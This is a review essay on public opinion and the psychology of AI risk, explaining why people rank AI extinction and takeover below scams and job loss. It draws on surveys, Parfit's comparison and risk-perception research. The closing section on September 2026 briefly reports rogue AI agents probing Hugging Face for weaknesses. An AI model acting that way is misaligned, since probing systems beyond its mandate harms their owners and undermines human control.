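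The only clear effect on concern about immediate risks was an increase, in the first experiment. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the findings, treats them as an example of a general pattern in which worrying about one AI risk usually goes along with worrying about others. That pattern fits the Clearer Thinking survey, in which people who worried about one AI harm tended to worry about the others too.

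None of this rules out distraction within a ministry or a research council. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat chatbots as persons, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Ratings are also a poor test of priorities, because a respondent could keep rating job loss an eight and still want the next official hired to work on extinction instead. Hoes was rightly careful in a press release, AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025), and said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

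### How unlikely is "unlikely"?

People do not have a stable estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 US adults to give the chance of this happening by 2100 as a percentage. The median answer was 15 per cent and the mean was 26 per cent, but the most common answer was about 1 per cent, and 13 per cent of people said zero. Two months earlier, the same organisation had offered verbal options instead of percentages, and about two-thirds of Americans called extinction from AI "not at all likely".

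People give far lower estimates of extinction risk from AI when asked for odds instead of percentages. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed US college graduates, whose median estimate for extinction through AI by 2100 was 2 per cent. It then gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The examples may have lowered the answers, but a percentage scale may also raise them.

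Questions without a deadline also make survey answers harder to interpret. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) covers a YouGov survey in which, despite the headline, 61 per cent also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. It seems likely that many respondents had not thought the two answers through together, although AI could destroy humanity without being cleverer than people.

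Hoes and Gilardi found that the same people rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, and that comparison is better evidence than any single percentage. If the percentages do reflect what people believe, low likelihood can't fully explain why they rank everyday harms first. A 15 per cent chance of everyone dying is enormous, so someone who believed in it and still put scams first would have to be judging severity or urgency in an unusual way.

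### Parfit's three outcomes

To find out how bad people think extinction is, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everyone agrees that peace is best and the third outcome worst. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction destroys humanity's whole future, but he predicted that most people would disagree.

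Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction on 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. They replaced his nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and lowered the death toll in the middle outcome to 80 per cent so that recovery would seem more plausible. As Parfit predicted, few people found extinction "uniquely bad", which the paper defines as thinking the step from 80 to 100 per cent is bigger than the step from no catastrophe to 80 per cent. In the British sample, only 23 per cent of those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order thought so.

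Some arithmetic shows what that answer implies. Let N be the number of people alive and V the value of humanity's future, measured in present lives. If survivors of the middle outcome could recover fully, the first step costs 0.8N and the second costs 0.2N + V. The second step is bigger when

0.2N + V > 0.8N, which means V > 0.6N

With eight billion people alive, the future has to be worth more than 4.8 billion present lives for extinction to be uniquely bad. Bostrom, quoted by Schubert and colleagues, conservatively estimates humanity's potential at 10^16 future lives. Anyone who accepts that figure and gives each future life even a millionth of the weight of a present one should find extinction uniquely bad. Most respondents therefore either give possible future people almost no weight, doubt that humanity's future will be that long, or don't think about the future at all.

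Other versions of the question suggest that not thinking about it is a large part of the answer. Each participant saw one version.

| Version of the question | British sample: extinction uniquely bad | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
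| People die, but survivors' descendants enjoy a long and very happy future | 77% | 67% |

Replacing people with zebras removes much of the horror of the immediate deaths, and sterilisation removes the deaths altogether. Both changes made the loss of the future count for more, though in the American sample the sterilisation result fell just short of significance. Simply reminding participants that humanity could recover from an 80 per cent loss, but not from a total one, doubled the share in both samples. In a blog post also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert concludes that lay views on how bad extinction would be may be relatively unstable, partly because most people haven't thought much about it.

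Some evidence suggests that people value humanity's survival for its own sake once a question draws their attention to it. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, people preferred a small human population that lasts a very long time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger, shorter-lived one.

People who care most about these risks answer differently without any prompting. Schubert and colleagues recruited 71 people, mostly through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. All of them named existential risk reduction as their most important cause. Of the 28 who saw the plain question and gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. The group is tiny and self-selected, but the gap between its answers and the public's is wide.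 The public and the people most worried about extinction seem to disagree about what would be lost, as well as how likely extinction is.

Even so, Parfit's comparison explains less about AI polls than it might seem to. It is between killing everyone and killing most people, both of which are vastly worse than a wave of scams. A person can deny that extinction is uniquely bad and still think it dreadful. More than three-quarters of the Americans in a preliminary study called extinction bad, and on average they felt strongly that it needed preventing.

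### A priority, but not the first

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) examined how high a priority people consider human extinction, as well as how bad they think it would be. They ran five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024. The questions covered extinction from any cause, including nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids, so the results apply to AI only indirectly.

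Their respondents did not dismiss the subject. In the first American sample, 92 per cent thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. The median respondent guessed that the world spends 2 per cent of its income on reducing it and thought it should spend 11 per cent. Sixty-three per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general".

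That agreement did not hold when another group of 251 Americans ranked eight social issues. Extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. The standard deviation of its rank was 2.73, higher than the 2.29 expected if everybody had placed it at random, so many people must have put it near the top and many others near the bottom.

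Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction is this century, and how likely it would have to be to deserve top priority. The median American answers were 5 per cent and 30 per cent, and the median Chinese answers were 15 and 40. Among the Americans, 71 per cent gave a higher figure for the second question than for the first, which suggests that they don't think extinction is likely enough to deserve top priority.

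But these thresholds are a weak guide to what people want. In the same survey, 63 per cent of respondents called prevention the very highest priority and 71 per cent set a threshold higher than their own estimate, so at least 34 per cent (63 + 71 − 100) did both and contradicted themselves.

Two experiments tested whether the thresholds affect people's priorities. In one, 1,000 Americans said how likely human extinction would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, which lowered their median threshold for extinction to 9.5 per cent, from 20 per cent without the city question. If people ranked issues by comparing likelihood with a threshold, this should have raised the priority they gave to preventing extinction, but it had no detectable effect. On a scale from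 −3 (strongly favour current issues such as health care) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

In the other experiment, some of the 568 participants took a 10–15 minute course in expected value, the method of multiplying the probability of an outcome by its size. They learned that preparing for an unlikely volcanic eruption can be worthwhile if it would kill thousands. Most passed the practice questions, and they were told to apply the method to the questions that followed. Their priorities were almost the same as the untrained group's (−0.69 against −0.68), but their median estimate of the chance of extinction was lower, at 5 per cent against 12 per cent.

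This unintended result is better evidence on the role of likelihood than the intended one. The estimated chance of extinction more than halved, yet the priority given to preventing it stayed the same. The result isn't conclusive, because the course also taught that high stakes can justify acting on small probabilities, and the two lessons may have cancelled out. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities are relatively fixed. The averages in their own studies count somewhat against that, since participants in the city experiment leaned towards preventing extinction and those in the training experiment leaned towards current issues, on the same scale and only two months apart. Priorities seem to depend on some aspect of how the survey presents the subject, even if arguments about probability don't change them.

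### Where the order flips

A worked example shows how likelihood, badness and urgency combine. Suppose that people rank harms by a score:

score = perceived probability × severity × nearness

Nobody has shown that people calculate like this, and the numbers here are illustrative. Dana, the imaginary nurse, earlier rated scams as certain, with a severity of six, and extinction as 2 per cent likely, with a severity of ten. Scams are happening now, so their nearness is 1. She gives extinction a nearness of 0.5, roughly the weight of a harm 14 years away if its importance shrinks by 5 per cent a year.

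Scams: 1 × 6 × 1 = 6

Extinction: 0.02 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.1

Scams score 60 times as high as extinction. For extinction to overtake them through probability alone, Dana would have to put its chance above 6 ÷ (10 × 0.5) = 1.2, or 120 per cent, which is impossible. Even if she treated extinction as just as near as scams, she would have to put its chance above 60 per cent, so no realistic warning about AI would change her ranking.

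Severity has a much larger effect. With the probability still at 2 per cent and the nearness at 0.5, extinction ranks above scams once its severity exceeds 6 ÷ (0.02 × 0.5) = 600, a hundred times that of scams. If asked directly, Dana would surely say that the death of everyone, including her children, is more than a hundred times as bad as more fraud, but she can't express that on a ten-point scale.

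If she thinks extinction is 10,000 times as bad, its severity is 60,000. It then ranks first unless its nearness is below 6 ÷ (0.02 × 60,000) = 0.005. At 5 per cent a year, a harm has that weight when it is about 103 years away. To keep scams first, she would need to care very little about the future, think extinction far less likely than 2 per cent, or rank harms without multiplying these factors.

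When people rank AI harms against one another, the evidence suggests that they place catastrophe below everyday harms mainly because they think it less likely. Their ratings of existential and immediate risks differ most on likelihood. But low likelihood produces this ranking only because people's sense of severity, or the scale they express it on, doesn't grow nearly in proportion to the number of deaths. For a sizeable minority, low perceived severity may matter more than low likelihood, since roughly a third of the people Coleman and colleagues asked did not call extinction bad.

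"Less pressing" is the better explanation for why people rank extinction below public issues such as health care and poverty, though mostly by elimination. Most people think extinction bad and preventable, and a lower estimate of its likelihood did not change its priority. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously examine how far people put present suffering first. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives, and Trippenbach and colleagues similarly argue that people find nothing in extinction stories that they can relate to themselves. Both are plausible interpretations of the polls rather than tests. A proper test would tell some respondents that an AI catastrophe would come in five years and others in fifty, keep its probability and death toll the same, and see whether its rank changed.

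## Which features of a risk make people worry about it?

Americans rank AI takeover, in which AI systems would seize control from humans and nobody could stop them, near the bottom of their AI fears. They rank it well below job loss, which is an old problem and seldom kills anyone. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that hazards seem riskier when they are new, involuntary, uncontrollable and deadly to huge numbers of people at once. A takeover would have all of these features, so these findings suggest that people would fear it most.

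### From nine ratings to two factors

The finding about dreadful and unfamiliar hazards comes from the *psychometric paradigm*, a research tradition that explains perceived risk by how people rate a hazard's qualities. It grew out of a dispute about how much risk a society should accept. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineer, tried to answer this using data on accidents and benefits. He concluded that, for equal benefits, the public tolerates roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein explain that Starr had to assume society had already found about the right balance of risk and benefit by trial and error. They doubted such assumptions, so in 1978 they and two colleagues published a study that asked people directly.

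Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated that study almost unchanged with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The participants judged 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. One group ranked them by the risk of dying, gave the least risky item 10 points and scored the others relative to it, so an item with twice the risk got 20. Another group did the same for benefits.

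Everyone then rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death or injury comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- how far skill or care can prevent harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel a gut dread
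- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Many of these ratings overlap. In the 2013 data, the hazards that people dreaded were also usually the ones they thought fatal (a correlation of 0.75) and the ones they thought would kill many people at once (0.68). *Factor analysis* uses such overlaps to replace nine numbers with two. In simplified notation, the average rating of a hazard h on a quality q is

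rating(h, q) ≈ average(q) + a(q) × D(h) + b(q) × U(h)

D and U are the hazard's scores on the two factors, and a and b show how closely each quality is tied to each factor. A computer finds the values that best reproduce the ratings. The researchers then named each factor based on the qualities that go with it. They called D *dread risk* because it goes with catastrophic, fatal and uncontrollable hazards, and U *unknown risk* because it goes with hazards that are new, poorly understood and delayed in their effects.

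Dread is the better supported of the two. Slovic and colleagues found that the higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier ordinary people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that dread had even more influence than in 1978, and their participants ranked the 30 hazards by risk in nearly the same order as the 1978 participants had (a rank correlation of 0.83).

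The evidence that unfamiliarity makes people worry is weaker. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including artificial intelligence. The main dimension in their data resembled dread and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. The second dimension explained only slightly more of the variation in ratings than the third, fourth or fifth. It also did not match the "unknown" factor from earlier research, because newness and lack of knowledge were tied at least as closely to the first dimension. Unfamiliarity may therefore be part of what makes a hazard dreadful rather than a separate source of worry.

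### Where AI harms would fall

Putting the nine questions to three AI harms gives rough positions on the map. These are illustrative, not survey results.

| Harm | Dread | Unfamiliarity | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Low to middling | Low | Seldom fatal, and machines have replaced workers for centuries |
| Deepfakes | Middling | Middling | The technique is new and hard to spot, but forgery is old |
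| AI takeover | Very high | Very high | Could kill billions at once, has no precedent, and nobody could opt out |

In Anthropic's survey, job loss ranked first among people's worries, misinformation third and rogue AI last. The map would predict the reverse, with takeover first, deepfakes second and job loss last.

The mismatch looks less strange given the hazards and questions the researchers chose. All 30 hazards already existed, so participants never had to decide whether a danger was real, and none of the nine questions was about how likely a disaster was. People can dread something and still think it improbable, and *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* gives nuclear war as an example.

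Fox-Glassman and Weber's data contain another. The score below, a crude substitute for the dread factor, averages their ratings of how catastrophic, dreaded, fatal and uncontrollable each hazard is.

| Technology | Crude dread score (1–7) | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 5.7 | 64 |
| Commercial aviation | 5.3 | 34 |
| Handguns | 4.3 | 77 |
| Motor vehicles | 3.7 | 50 |
| Bicycles | 2.5 | 20 |

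Flying scores almost as high on dread as nuclear power, yet participants thought it about half as risky, and less risky than driving, presumably because they knew that airliners rarely crash. Most people may likewise dread an AI takeover but think it improbable, which would fit Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people rate existential risks as less likely than immediate ones. If so, we still need to explain why takeover seems so unlikely or remote.

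The map also leaves out how people reason about dangers they have never faced. Slovic and colleagues describe work by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, who asked people to judge how similar various hazards were. People grouped homicide with war and terrorism, although its ratings on the nine qualities were very different from theirs. Johnson and Tversky suspected that such resemblances guide reactions to new risks. For example, after somebody poisoned packets of the painkiller Tylenol, people became afraid of other over-the-counter drugs but not of foods, which are just as easy to tamper with. Dread of reactor accidents should carry over to AI takeover if people think the two are alike, but it may not if takeover reminds them of a Hollywood film.

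### Examples that come to mind

According to the *availability heuristic*, people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. In a 1978 experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues had people estimate the annual deaths from 41 causes. Participants thought accidents killed about as many Americans as diseases did, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. The news covers accidents but not most deaths from disease. By the same reasoning, voice-cloning scams and redundancies should seem more likely than an AI takeover, because people have heard of real cases.

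The best evidence on AI comes from Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. In August 2025 they gave 960 people in the United States short scenarios, mostly based on real incidents, about a fictional chatbot called Waso. Some participants read only about a task, such as asking Waso for a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy, and had to think of something that could go wrong. Others also read what went wrong (the recipe contained nuts) and judged how likely that was in real life.

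When participants had to think of a failure themselves, 28 per cent of answers were about unsatisfactory output and 27 per cent about made-up information. Hardly anyone mentioned malicious use or the way developers collect data, although both are common in public reports of AI incidents. Li and colleagues conclude that people notice the failures they experience directly. Any user can see a wrong answer, but few see where a company got its training data.

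However, participants thought failures in how people use AI, such as students handing in chatbot-written essays, were more likely than the failures that came to mind most often. Li and colleagues suggest that news coverage made these failures of use familiar, and that the design of their scenarios may also have contributed to the result. That is plausible, but it exposes a weakness in the availability account. If personal experience explains one result and the news explains the opposite one, the account would fit almost any result.

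The study has other limits as a test of why AI takeover ranks low. None of the 24 scenarios involved a takeover, and 93 per cent of participants already used generative AI. Most scenarios put the participant in the role of the user, which makes malicious use harder to think of. Li and colleagues also did not vary how many examples people had seen.

Takeover is also easy to picture because, as Trippenbach and colleagues point out, *The Matrix* and *Terminator* have given the public images of it. Availability can therefore explain the low ranking only if people discount fictional examples and try to recall real ones. They probably do, but nobody has shown this for AI.

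### Near and far

Theories of *psychological distance* hold that dangers distant in time, place or experience seem abstract and therefore less worrying. In experiments from 2004, Sucharita Chandran and Geeta Menon found that a health hazard seemed riskier when they described it as striking people "every day" rather than "every year", which made it feel closer and more concrete.

Li and colleagues offer some support for this in the case of AI. Most of their participants thought the failures and harms in the scenarios were likely. In an earlier study, Tolsdorf and colleagues used a general list of chatbot risks and found that people thought most of them unlikely. Li and colleagues suspect that presenting the risks as stories explains the difference. But the two studies used different participants and questions, and in the Clearer Thinking survey, longer and more vivid descriptions barely raised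 concern.

Participants also tended to rate physical harms, such as injury or death, as less likely than other kinds. One who read the nut allergy scenario said they had asked AI for recipes but wouldn't do so in this case because it "could be life and death". It is sensible to expect fewer deaths than spoiled meals, since people take more care when a mistake could kill. Some respondents may reason the same way about AI takeover and assume that somebody would step in long before it happened.

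The evidence contradicts the simplest version of the distance account, that people worry about whatever will hurt them personally. Travis M. reports in *What's scaring people about AI?* that 43 per cent of the Clearer Thinking participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while only 2.4 per cent were more concerned for themselves. If self-interest drove worry, people would also worry more about takeover than they do, because it would kill or subjugate them along with everyone else.

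A better explanation is that people worry about harms they can relate to something they know, whether or not they expect to be the victim. Someone with no children can easily imagine a parent's terror at a fake call from a kidnapped daughter. Trippenbach and colleagues emphasize this *self-reference effect*, the tendency to remember and engage with information that connects to one's own life. This explanation also fits Anthropic's survey, in which the leading fears were of familiar kinds of harm that few people had suffered. No one has yet tested whether distance in time matters for AI.

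### Big numbers and fast growth

*Scope insensitivity* means that people's concern grows far less than proportionally with the number of victims. In a 1993 study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked how much people would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. People who read that 2,000 birds were at risk offered $80 on average, those who read 20,000 offered $78, and those who read 200,000 offered $88.

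Slovic and colleagues describe a formula that analysts have proposed for the social cost of an accident that kills N people, which shows how extreme this result is:

cost = N^α

Many analysts assumed that α is greater than 1, meaning that one accident with 100 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with one death each. In the bird study, a hundredfold increase in N raised the offers by only 10 per cent, which implies an α of about 0.02 (log 1.1 ÷ log 100). If people felt that way about human lives, the deaths of eight billion would trouble them only about 1.6 times as much as one death. Nobody has shown that they do, but even with a much larger α, a common harm could outrank an improbable catastrophe.

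Slovic and colleagues doubted that any simple function of the number of deaths could capture how much an accident matters to society. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused no immediate deaths, yet it shook the whole nuclear industry. They proposed that an accident matters partly because of what it reveals about possible future trouble. On that view, the public would tend to worry less about AI takeover, because there has been no smaller version of it to learn from.

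There is little evidence on scope insensitivity for AI risks. Hoes and Gilardi's respondents gave existential and immediate risks similar impact ratings, but the ten-point scale could explain the similarity. Each participant in the bird study saw only one number, whereas someone who ranks AI harms sees extinction and scams side by side. People are usually more sensitive to scale when they can compare, so scope insensitivity should be weaker in the surveys where takeover comes last.

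People also tend to underestimate exponential growth, an error called *exponential growth bias*. William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria found in 1975 that when people extrapolated a rapidly growing series by intuition, often two-thirds of them gave less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them didn't help. Something that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold in ten years, but a person who sees it go from 1 to 2 in the first year and expects it to keep adding 1 a year will predict 11.

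Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this bias makes warnings about AI systems that improve themselves feel unrealistic, but they cite no test of the idea on AI. The bias also does not easily explain why people fear some AI risks more than others. Anyone who underestimates how fast AI will improve should also underestimate how many jobs it will take, yet most Americans in the Pew Research Center's survey expected job losses. The bias could still explain why people think an AI takeover is far off, but only if the abilities needed for one do grow exponentially.

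### Good feelings and bad ones

People may also judge a risk by whether they like the thing that causes it, which psychologists call the *affect heuristic*. This would explain why people who think a technology is useful often think it is safe as well, a pattern that *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes as consistent across technologies. In 2000, Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested the mechanism by giving people information about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. People's judgements of its risks often shifted too, even though they had learned nothing new about them.

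This pattern doesn't always appear. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit across their 30 technologies, and the original 1978 study found none either. This may be partly because one group rated the risks and another rated the benefits. If a person's liking for a technology influences both judgements, the effect should be clearest when the same person makes both.

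Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, did ask the same people for both. They had a representative sample of 1,100 people in Germany rate short statements about what AI might do in the next decade, from raising living standards to regarding humans as a threat. Each person saw 15 of the 71 statements and rated how likely it was, how risky, how useful and how positive or negative overall. Across the 71 topics, average risk and benefit ratings accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the overall verdict:

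overall value ≈ 0.71 × benefit − 0.50 × risk

All three are in standard deviations, so they can be compared directly, and perceived benefits counted for more than perceived risks. The perceived likelihood of an outcome had no significant relationship with how people valued it.

A fit of 96 per cent is suspiciously good, and suggests that the three ratings mostly captured one underlying feeling. People also disagreed in ways the averages don't show. Still, it is useful to separate value from likelihood, because people can think an AI outcome would be terrible without expecting it, as they apparently do with nuclear war.

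Affect is therefore a poor explanation for takeover's low rank. Few people can have warm feelings about takeover, so it should rank near the top if feelings decided the order. Affect probably does influence how worried a person is about AI in general. In Li and colleagues' study, most casual users and most proficient users had a good opinion of generative AI's impact, while most non-users had a bad one.

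### Thoughts of death

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction may rank low because people would rather not think about dying. They draw on *terror management theory*, which holds that reminders of death create anxiety and that people protect themselves by clinging to their worldview. In a classic 1989 experiment, Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues asked 22 municipal judges in Arizona to set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had first answered questions about their own death set bail at an average of $455, compared with $50 for the rest.

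The theory's replication record is mixed. A 2010 review by Brian Burke and colleagues covered 277 experiments and found a moderate effect on average, but journals tend to publish successes, which inflates such averages. Many Labs 4, published in 2022, repeated one of the theory's best-known experiments in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants. In the original, Americans who had written about their own death became fonder of an author who praised the United States. The new laboratories found no such effect, whether or not they had advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory, including one of its founders, replied that several laboratories had tested too few people. They reported an effect when they reanalysed the data under stricter criteria.

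Even if the theory is right, setting higher bail or preferring a patriotic author is very different from giving a low rating to AI extinction. The little evidence on AI suggests that hearing about the risk raises people's estimates of it. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the organisers of a Harvard University discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* surveyed 89 attendees before and after the event. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it, though a defensive reaction should have pushed some estimates down. But people who avoid thinking about death are unlikely to attend a discussion of a book with that title, so the audience wasn't typical.

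Two of Trippenbach and colleagues' own examples also count against the idea. One is the strong public interest in reports of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, a story about death. The other is *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that they credit with moving public opinion. They reply that nuclear war was not an abstraction in 1983, because people knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. That is a good reply, but it explains the public's response by familiarity, and the fear of death adds little to that explanation.

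### Whether anyone can do anything

A frightening message may achieve little if people see no way to act on it. In 1965 Howard Leventhal and colleagues urged students at Yale University to get a tetanus vaccination. About 3 per cent of those who received only the warning and the recommendation did so, compared with about 28 per cent of those who also got a campus map and help planning when to go. All the students already knew where the health centre was, so the extra help mattered because it gave them a specific way to act on their worry.

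By that standard, AI takeover is a bad cause for a campaign. Brauner and colleagues cite a British study by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal in which people felt powerless over AI's development and thought governments and companies controlled it. In the study by Li and colleagues, 49 per cent of participants said governments or regulators should deal with AI's harms and 47 per cent named AI companies, but only 12 per cent named users. Against everyday harms, a parent can take a phone away from a child, and a worker can look for another job. Seismic's messages about extinction may have done so badly at prompting people to act because people saw nothing similar they could do.

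The idea that feeling powerless makes people worry less conflicts with the psychometric findings, in which lack of control makes people dread a hazard more. The two results are compatible if helplessness makes people more afraid but less willing to act. Powerlessness would then lower the rank of AI takeover in a survey about priorities or petitions, but not in a survey about fear alone.

### Which explanations hold up

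The table ranks the explanations by how well the evidence supports them as reasons for takeover's low place, with the best supported first.

| Explanation | Evidence on AI | Evidence from other hazards |
|---|---|---|
| No real example to recall, and nothing familiar to relate it to | Indirect: people name the failures they have met, and their leading fears are of familiar kinds | Strong |
| Little anyone can do | People feel powerless, but nobody has tested the effect on rankings | Strong for action; for worry it points the other way |
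| Scope insensitivity | Ambiguous impact ratings | Strong, but mostly when people see one number at a time |
| Distance in time | No direct test | Moderate |
| Exponential growth bias | No direct test; people do expect large job losses | Strong for extrapolating numbers |
| Affect | Good for how people value AI, but predicts a high rank for takeover | Mixed |
| Avoiding thoughts of death | One small study, which points the other way | Disputed |

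Of these explanations, only the first, the affect account and, barely, the last have had anything like a test on AI, and none of those tests measured why people rank AI takeover where they do. The others rest on studies about birds, vaccinations and series of numbers.

The first explanation comes first because it also accounts for the psychometric map's errors. People fear hazards such as nuclear power and handguns for their qualities, once they accept that the hazards are real. AI takeover has those qualities but no recorded cases, while misuse of AI, which people rank above AI acting on its own, has many. If recorded cases are the main reason for this order, takeover should rise in the rankings when the public learns of real incidents in which AI systems escaped human control, and repeated warnings without incidents should have much less effect.

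## Do warnings and incidents change the ranking?

To test whether real incidents move AI takeover up the ranking more than warnings do, researchers have to ask the same question at different times, or ask the same people before and after an event. A high figure from a new question can't show that anyone has changed their mind. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* reports that comparable figures over several years are rare because most AI opinion surveys cover only one point in time.

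### Concern about extinction fell, then recovered

Since April 2023, YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. The table combines YouGov's first results with later ones from MarketingProfs, YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026).

| Date of survey | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
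| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

In spring 2026 Americans were about as concerned as they had been three years earlier, although AI had become far more capable. Concern had dipped in between, then rose by 9 points from the end of 2024 to spring 2026. That change is too large to be sampling error, since each of the later samples has a margin of error of about 4 points, which gives the difference between two of them a margin of about √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points.

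The first reading, in April 2023, may have reflected short-lived alarm, because more than 1,000 technology leaders had just signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some AI development. But opinion of AI in general changed in much the same way. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026. Fear of extinction may simply rise and fall with people's general opinion of AI.

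The Pew Research Center's figures have no such dip. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life jumped from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. During the months of the jump, people were first trying ChatGPT and the pause letter was in the news, and the survey can't separate the two influences. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that age groups have moved in opposite directions while the total has held steady. Among adults under 30, the share more concerned than excited rose from 42 to 55 per cent between 2023 and 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59 to 47 per cent.

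Expectations of job loss have risen more clearly. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who think AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years rose from 73 per cent in 2025 to 79 per cent in 2026, and Pew's figure for the next 20 years also rose. The evidence on workers' fears for their own jobs is mixed. In YouGov's surveys, 35 per cent of workers were concerned about losing their job, hours or pay because of AI in July 2023, and 36 per cent were in spring 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of workers concerned that AI might make their job obsolete rose from 21 to 30 per cent in a year. The two questions differ, so both results could be right, and in both polls only a minority of workers were concerned.

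### The whole list moved together

YouGov's surveys also show that concern about other AI harms rose alongside concern about extinction. Between March and June 2025, concern about extinction rose by 6 points, while the share of Americans who were *very* concerned rose by 5 points for each of four other harms: deepfakes, dependence on technology, loss of creativity and drive, and a decline in face-to-face contact. By spring 2026, none of these five figures had moved by more than another 2 points.

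So concern rose but the ranking stayed the same, at least until then. In the spring 2026 survey, 63 per cent were very concerned about deepfakes and 45 per cent about AI replacing human jobs. The lowest figure among the 15 harms on YouGov's list was 37 per cent, for the reinforcement of society's biases. Only 18 per cent were very concerned that AI would end the human race, about half the lowest figure on the list. YouGov asked about extinction in a separate question, so the comparison is rough, but the difference in format is unlikely to explain a gap that size.

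### September 2026

In September 2026, warnings and incidents reached the public together. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk had called for slower development of advanced AI. It also reported that rogue OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had looked for weaknesses in Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, two months before a major hack.

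Public First then surveyed 2,064 American adults for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September. Seventeen per cent thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. Quinnipiac's finding that 73 per cent were concerned about human survival came two weeks later. Neither result can be compared with an earlier one, so neither can show that the events of September changed public opinion.

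Polls that repeated earlier questions give mixed results. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey of 18–21 September, reported growing worry, as did its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in the week of the warnings. But the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed since March. Perhaps the news made people more worried about where AI is heading without changing their view of how it affects their daily lives.

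Even a sudden jump in concern would not show whether warnings or incidents caused it, because some of the warnings were about the incidents and both were in the news at the same time. Separating their effects would take a survey after an incident that no famous person had commented on, or after a warning that no incident had prompted. The prediction that real cases matter more than warnings has therefore not yet had a fair test.

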